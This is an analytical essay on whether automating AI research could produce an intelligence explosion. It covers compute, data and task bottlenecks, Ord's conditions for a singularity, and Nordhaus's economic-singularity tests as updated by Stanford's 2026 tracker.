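Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, researchers and computing power are probably good substitutes.

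The companies increased computing power per employee by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in its relative price, an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that enough automated researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments almost as large as the latest models. Each experiment then becomes more expensive as models grow, even though computing gets cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and full-scale training in the same proportion.

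The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, an error in it would not affect the results, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio.

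The more optimistic estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort.

Whether software alone can sustain an acceleration depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already predict some of this, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve their predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ceiling remains if this ability stays fixed. Automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest models. Nobody has shown that they can, so computing power remains the most serious candidate for stopping a software-only acceleration.

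### Data

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current pace of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them.

Companies have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which models produce their own examples. The method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It is less useful in biology, where an experiment may take weeks and produce ambiguous results.

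A data shortage may therefore limit what the loop produces more than the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. This acceleration would be real inside the laboratory but hard to detect in economic statistics. It might not stay narrow, however, because the system could discover methods that let AI learn other subjects from much less data.

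### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do only some research tasks, the remaining tasks limit total research output. Tadepalli calculates a ceiling of about a sixfold increase in output when AI can do half of the tasks. The ceiling rises to about 370-fold when AI can do 90% of them. Both figures use his preferred value of 0.61 for how well tasks substitute for one another. With a value of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human work in ordinary software development, the ceilings are about 2.5-fold and 22-fold.

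In Tadepalli's model, the acceleration sustains itself without full automation if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold research back, and if only capability improves, laboratories have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

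He estimates capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that research tasks vary in length the way the longer tasks in METR's test do. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The assumption is generous, since METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

Sustaining acceleration requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

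Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Acceleration never sustained itself when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but did so 85% of the time when efficiency progress was in its fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined. But Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so his results do not show that efficiency matters more than the supply of those chips.

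An experiment at METR gives a less favourable picture of what agents can do alone. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it matches a wider impression that agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements.

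Uneven ability can also produce a brief acceleration that looks like the start of a longer one. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Progress may be very fast at first, but even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that step to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and consider them very likely.

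### Linked hardware and software research

AI could also help to design and make better chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, models technologies that speed up one another's research. In a simple case, two feedback loops can together sustain acceleration even though neither would alone.

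Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate at which people and machines improve software by 0.8% and the rate at which they improve hardware by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware raises hardware's rate by 0.8% and software's by 0.3%. If only software gets 1% better, its rate of improvement rises by just 0.8%, so its percentage growth slows. If both get 1% better, both rates rise by 1.1%, so the percentage growth of each speeds up.

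According to Chan and colleagues, the working paper shows that sufficiently fast automation of both kinds of research could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks are hard to automate. It is unclear whether automation would be fast enough, and nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will matter. This route would also be slower than one through software alone, because new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

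Revenue from better AI could also pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens within AI companies, but note that investors still finance most of the spending. Local politics can interrupt this loop. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of local opposition.

### Training runs and the time for one round

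The tenfold acceleration is hard to reconcile with training runs that last three months or more. By the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks. If improvements took effect only through new three-month runs, each run would have to deliver roughly a hundredfold gain. Laboratories could shorten the wait by improving models after pretraining or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

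In Ord's model, a finite-time singularity requires both that the rounds shrink rapidly and that their gains add up without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

Shorter rounds do not always lead to a singularity. If the first round takes 12 months, the second six, the third four, and the nth 12/n, then ten rounds take about three years, a hundred about five, and a thousand about seven and a half. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds never fit into a finite time. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series, the total is finite, and AI reaches the singularity even if every round adds the same small amount.

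Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time when progress is continuous rather than divided into rounds. In the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, and the solution is doubly exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. Ord considers this form of faster-than-exponential growth more likely than a singularity, but the standard growth equation leaves it out because any r above 1 leads to a singularity.

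Ord expects that rounds will eventually stop getting shorter. If each round improves AI by 50% and rounds shorten from 12 months to three, yearly growth rises from 50% to about 400% and then stays there. AI may later approach a ceiling set by its hardware, algorithms or data, which would slow growth. He suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take.

These results limit what any measurement of the loop can prove, because a singularity depends on the whole future path of growth. A product above 1 this year is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, and a product below 1 cannot rule one out. The choice of measure also matters, since METR's time horizon could become infinite if a system merely stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

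Progress could be dangerously fast even without sustained acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, a decade of progress would take one year.

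## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, repeated in 2026

Faster AI research changes the wider economy only if other industries can use the results. In 2015 William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, asked whether rapid progress in computing would make the whole economy accelerate. He published the final version of his study as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He concluded that the singularity was not near and proposed tests for it, which researchers at Stanford University repeated in 2026.

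### A good that becomes almost free

In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) pointed out that people cannot eat electronic output, and that production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect of cheap computing therefore depends on how easily it can replace other goods and inputs. The elasticity of substitution measures this.

Suppose a household spends half its income on digital goods and half on everything else, such as meals and haircuts. Digital goods then become 100 times cheaper, while other prices and the household's income stay the same.

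| Elasticity of substitution | Share of income then spent on digital goods | Rise in what the income buys | Rise if digital goods became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 99% | about 50 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the household soon has all the digital goods it wants and spends almost everything on meals and haircuts, so further progress in computing hardly helps it. At an elasticity of 2, it keeps replacing other things with digital goods and gains from every further price cut.

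Nordhaus checked which case fits American consumers, using 89 categories of spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. This shift in spending slowed the growth of consumption, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories of information technology gained a larger share as their prices fell, though the statistics did not consistently show an elasticity above 1.

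Consumers' choices could not cause a singularity even with a high elasticity. If consumers spent almost everything on digital goods, their consumption would grow only as fast as the digital sector improved.

### Machines that pay for more machines

Nordhaus found a stronger mechanism in production, because firms can reinvest what computers produce in more computers. In his model, output comes from labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. Labour is constant or grows slowly, while information capital improves at a steady rate h. If the elasticity between the two is below 1, labour holds output back and growth per person eventually stops. If it is above 1, capital does more and more of the work, until

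growth rate of output = h + s × (output / capital)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Suppose h is 10% a year, s is 20% and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. The economy then grows by 20% a year. After seven years of improvement, a dollar of capital produces about a dollar a year, so growth reaches 30%. Seven years later it reaches 50%.

This growth is doubly exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing. In Nordhaus's simulation, with 10% yearly improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages rise faster and faster because total income grows so quickly.

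Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore leaves out recursive self-improvement. Nordhaus's tests show whether machines are replacing labour across the economy. They do not measure r, the returns to research effort, and AI could speed up its own research for some time without changing the test results.

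### Simon's forecast of 1965

Nordhaus also discusses an older forecast that conflicts with his model. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that computers would "in our time" be able to do anything a person can. But he expected them to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

The first half was wrong on any ordinary reading of "in our time". Simon died in 2001, when computers could do only a small part of what people do. Even in 2026, there are many physical jobs they cannot do.

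The second half has held up. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and slowed after 1970, so Simon was right that it would not accelerate, though he did not foresee the slowdown. His more interesting claim was that productivity would grow at much the same pace even with machines able to do anything. That remains untested, because no such machines exist.

Nordhaus thinks the two halves of Simon's position are probably incompatible. Output per pilot doubles when an airline reduces the crew from two pilots to one, but once a drone needs no pilot, the number of pilots no longer limits output. Simon could have answered that a machine able to do a job may still cost more than a person, but that answer works only while the machines stay expensive, and in Nordhaus's model they become better value every year.

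### The six tests

If the economy were approaching a singularity driven by information capital, several statistics should change before growth becomes explosive. Nordhaus looked for these changes in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. When a test was positive, he extended the trend to estimate when growth would pass 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of national income.

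The most important test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Nordhaus reviewed earlier studies and recent data and called the result ambiguous. He put the elasticity close to 1, but the evidence was too uncertain to show whether it was above or below. For information capital alone it seemed to be above 1, but for computing equipment it may have fallen below 1 after 2000.

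A second prediction is that productivity growth will rise. Nordhaus used growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It averaged only about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, well below its rate in the 1950s, so the result was negative. A positive result would have been hard to interpret, because many other things can raise productivity growth.

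Capital's share of income should also rise, since income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of machines. It rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and nearly 0.5 after 2000. At the faster rate, it would go from about 40% to 80% by around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to estimate the trend. Nordhaus counted this test as positive but warned that nobody understood the cause well. His measure includes all income except wages and benefits, and some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or to errors in the data.

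The fourth test compares the stock of capital with output. Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow ever faster than output. Instead, the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital had grown faster than output, but it was too small a share of total capital to reverse the trend.

If a singularity were approaching, information capital should also make up a growing share of all capital, and this was the other test with a positive result. Most of the increase came from intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. Nordhaus extended the trend and found that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the total.

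The last test looks for acceleration that official statistics miss. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that the statistics could not measure what Silicon Valley produced. Nordhaus agreed that statisticians had underestimated some products, such as mobile phones. But many improvements would still show up in the industries that use them. If a trucking company's software gets better and nobody records the improvement, the company delivers more goods with the same recorded inputs, so its measured productivity rises. Nordhaus found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

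Three tests were negative, one was ambiguous and two were weakly positive. This is good evidence that the economy had not begun to accelerate by the mid-2010s. The projected dates are much less reliable because they assume that a slow trend will continue for a century. Nordhaus wrote that the elasticity need not stay constant, and past data on spreadsheets and machine tools cannot show how well a much more capable AI will replace workers.

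Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* likewise argues that economic extrapolation gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. It cites Ajeya Cotra's earlier estimate of a roughly 50% chance that AI would push world growth to between 20% and 30% a year by 2050, and about an 80% chance that it would do so by 2100.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

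The Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing an updated version of the tests in June 2026. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) dropped the elasticity and unrecorded productivity because neither has timely, regularly updated estimates. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because the direction it should move is unclear. In Nordhaus's equations, each unit of capital eventually produces more and more output, so the ratio can fall as growth accelerates unless statisticians fully adjust capital for quality.

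| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2017 | Growth projected to pass 20% a year | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | ambiguous | no projection | dropped |
| Productivity growth rises | negative | no projection | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | positive | around 2100, give or take 20 years | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | negative | no projection | dropped |
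| Information capital's share rises | positive | more than 100 years away | two measures mild, one strong |
| Statistics miss productivity growth | negative | no projection | dropped |

The lab's reasons for its choice of tests are sound, but the choice affects the totals. The lab kept both tests that had been positive in Nordhaus's data and dropped three that had not.

The lab also divided the information-capital test into three measures and added seven indicators of its own:

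- Output growth and labour productivity growth were both neutral.
- The real interest rate on ten-year government bonds gave mild evidence. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Heavy government borrowing can also raise interest rates, however.
- Two measures of how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, anywhere in the supply chain, were both neutral. If the figure reached 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour, much like NASA's proposed lunar factory. For electronics it was flat or slightly falling.
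- Growth in total energy use was neutral, and growth in electricity generation gave mild evidence. Neither is a precise guide, because computers need far less energy per calculation than they used to.

In July, six of the 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had shown slightly weaker results for May, with seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The tracker still showed the July results in late August, although the lab describes its updates as monthly.

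### How an unbroken trend can count as strong evidence

The ratings depend on a statistical rule:

1. The lab fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of one unusual period to follow another. It first rescales shares, which cannot go above 100%, so that they have no upper limit.
2. It simulates many possible histories from this model and fits the trend again each time, to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself.
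3. It then simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 trend level, with only the usual random variation.
4. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything in between as neutral.

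The third step largely explains the rating for capital's share of income. Because the comparison is with a flat line, an indicator scores well even if it only keeps rising at its old pace. Suppose a share rises by half a percentage point a year and normally varies by about two points around its trend. By 2026 it would be eight points above its 2010 level, easily enough for "strong evidence", even if AI had no effect on it.

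The lab deliberately chose the flat line so that a lasting trend would count as evidence. That is reasonable, since Nordhaus's model predicts a long rise in capital's share. But the rise began well before modern AI, and greater market power or higher property income could also explain it. In a singularity, capital's share would rise together with productivity and output growth, but both of those were rated neutral. The other strong rating, for software and research as a share of all business capital, also reflects a long upward trend.

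The "mild" rating for computing and communications equipment may mean little, because it reflects a recovery to the share the equipment had in the early 2000s, and that earlier peak did not lead to explosive growth.

The overall count is also hard to interpret. Six of the 12 indicators reached the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected if each varied at random around a flat line. But several of the six measure overlapping things, and long trends that began before modern AI account for at least two.

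A neutral rating is only weak evidence against acceleration, because the test could miss a moderate gain from AI. If productivity growth averages 1% a year and normally varies by about one percentage point, it must reach about 1.8% to count as mild evidence of acceleration and 2.6% to count as strong evidence.

### How soon an acceleration would show

An acceleration confined to AI research might not change any of these statistics at first. If AI companies account for 0.5% of national output and double their production in a year, the economy grows by an extra half a percentage point, which is well within its normal variation. Faster research has even less immediate effect, because national accounts record what a company sells, not how quickly it improves its models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled is therefore compatible with Stanford's neutral ratings.

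Other businesses also need time to adopt new technology. One early reader of Nordhaus's study pointed out that firms took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. For this reason, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, wants faster evidence. He writes that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators".

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore also follows payroll records from 25,000 American firms. It found that since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. Employment tended to be weaker in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear link to how often people work with AI on tasks.

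This is relevant to Nordhaus's first test because it suggests that AI is replacing some young workers. But it is only a correlation, and another study that the lab cites attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work. It also doesn't show whether output is growing faster.

A more basic objection to the tests is that an intelligence explosion might begin suddenly, once AI can do some crucial part of research, and the economy would look normal until then. Nordhaus expected an approaching singularity to "flash warning signals" long in advance because he assumed that technology improves at a steady rate. The tests are much better at detecting a gradual takeover of work by machines than at predicting a sudden one.

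Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* replies to the first of these objections. It argues that smarter machines matter because they are more productive, so the right measure of a singularity is the growth rate of the world economy, and local improvements that do not affect the total do not count. This is too strict for forecasts about AI research itself, which can be right or wrong whatever happens to the economy. But forecasts of explosive economic growth must ultimately be tested against economic statistics.

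*Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, has already applied that test to Kurzweil's forecasts. It calculates that, on his account, American output should have grown by at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Up to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, as the housing boom began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

The larger the acceleration a forecaster predicts, the sooner it should show up in the statistics. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, a lasting rise from 2% to 4% takes about four years to become clear, while growth of 20% would be obvious within a year. Forecasters who expect a modest effect can therefore attribute several years of ordinary statistics to noise, but those who expect 20% growth by a particular date cannot.
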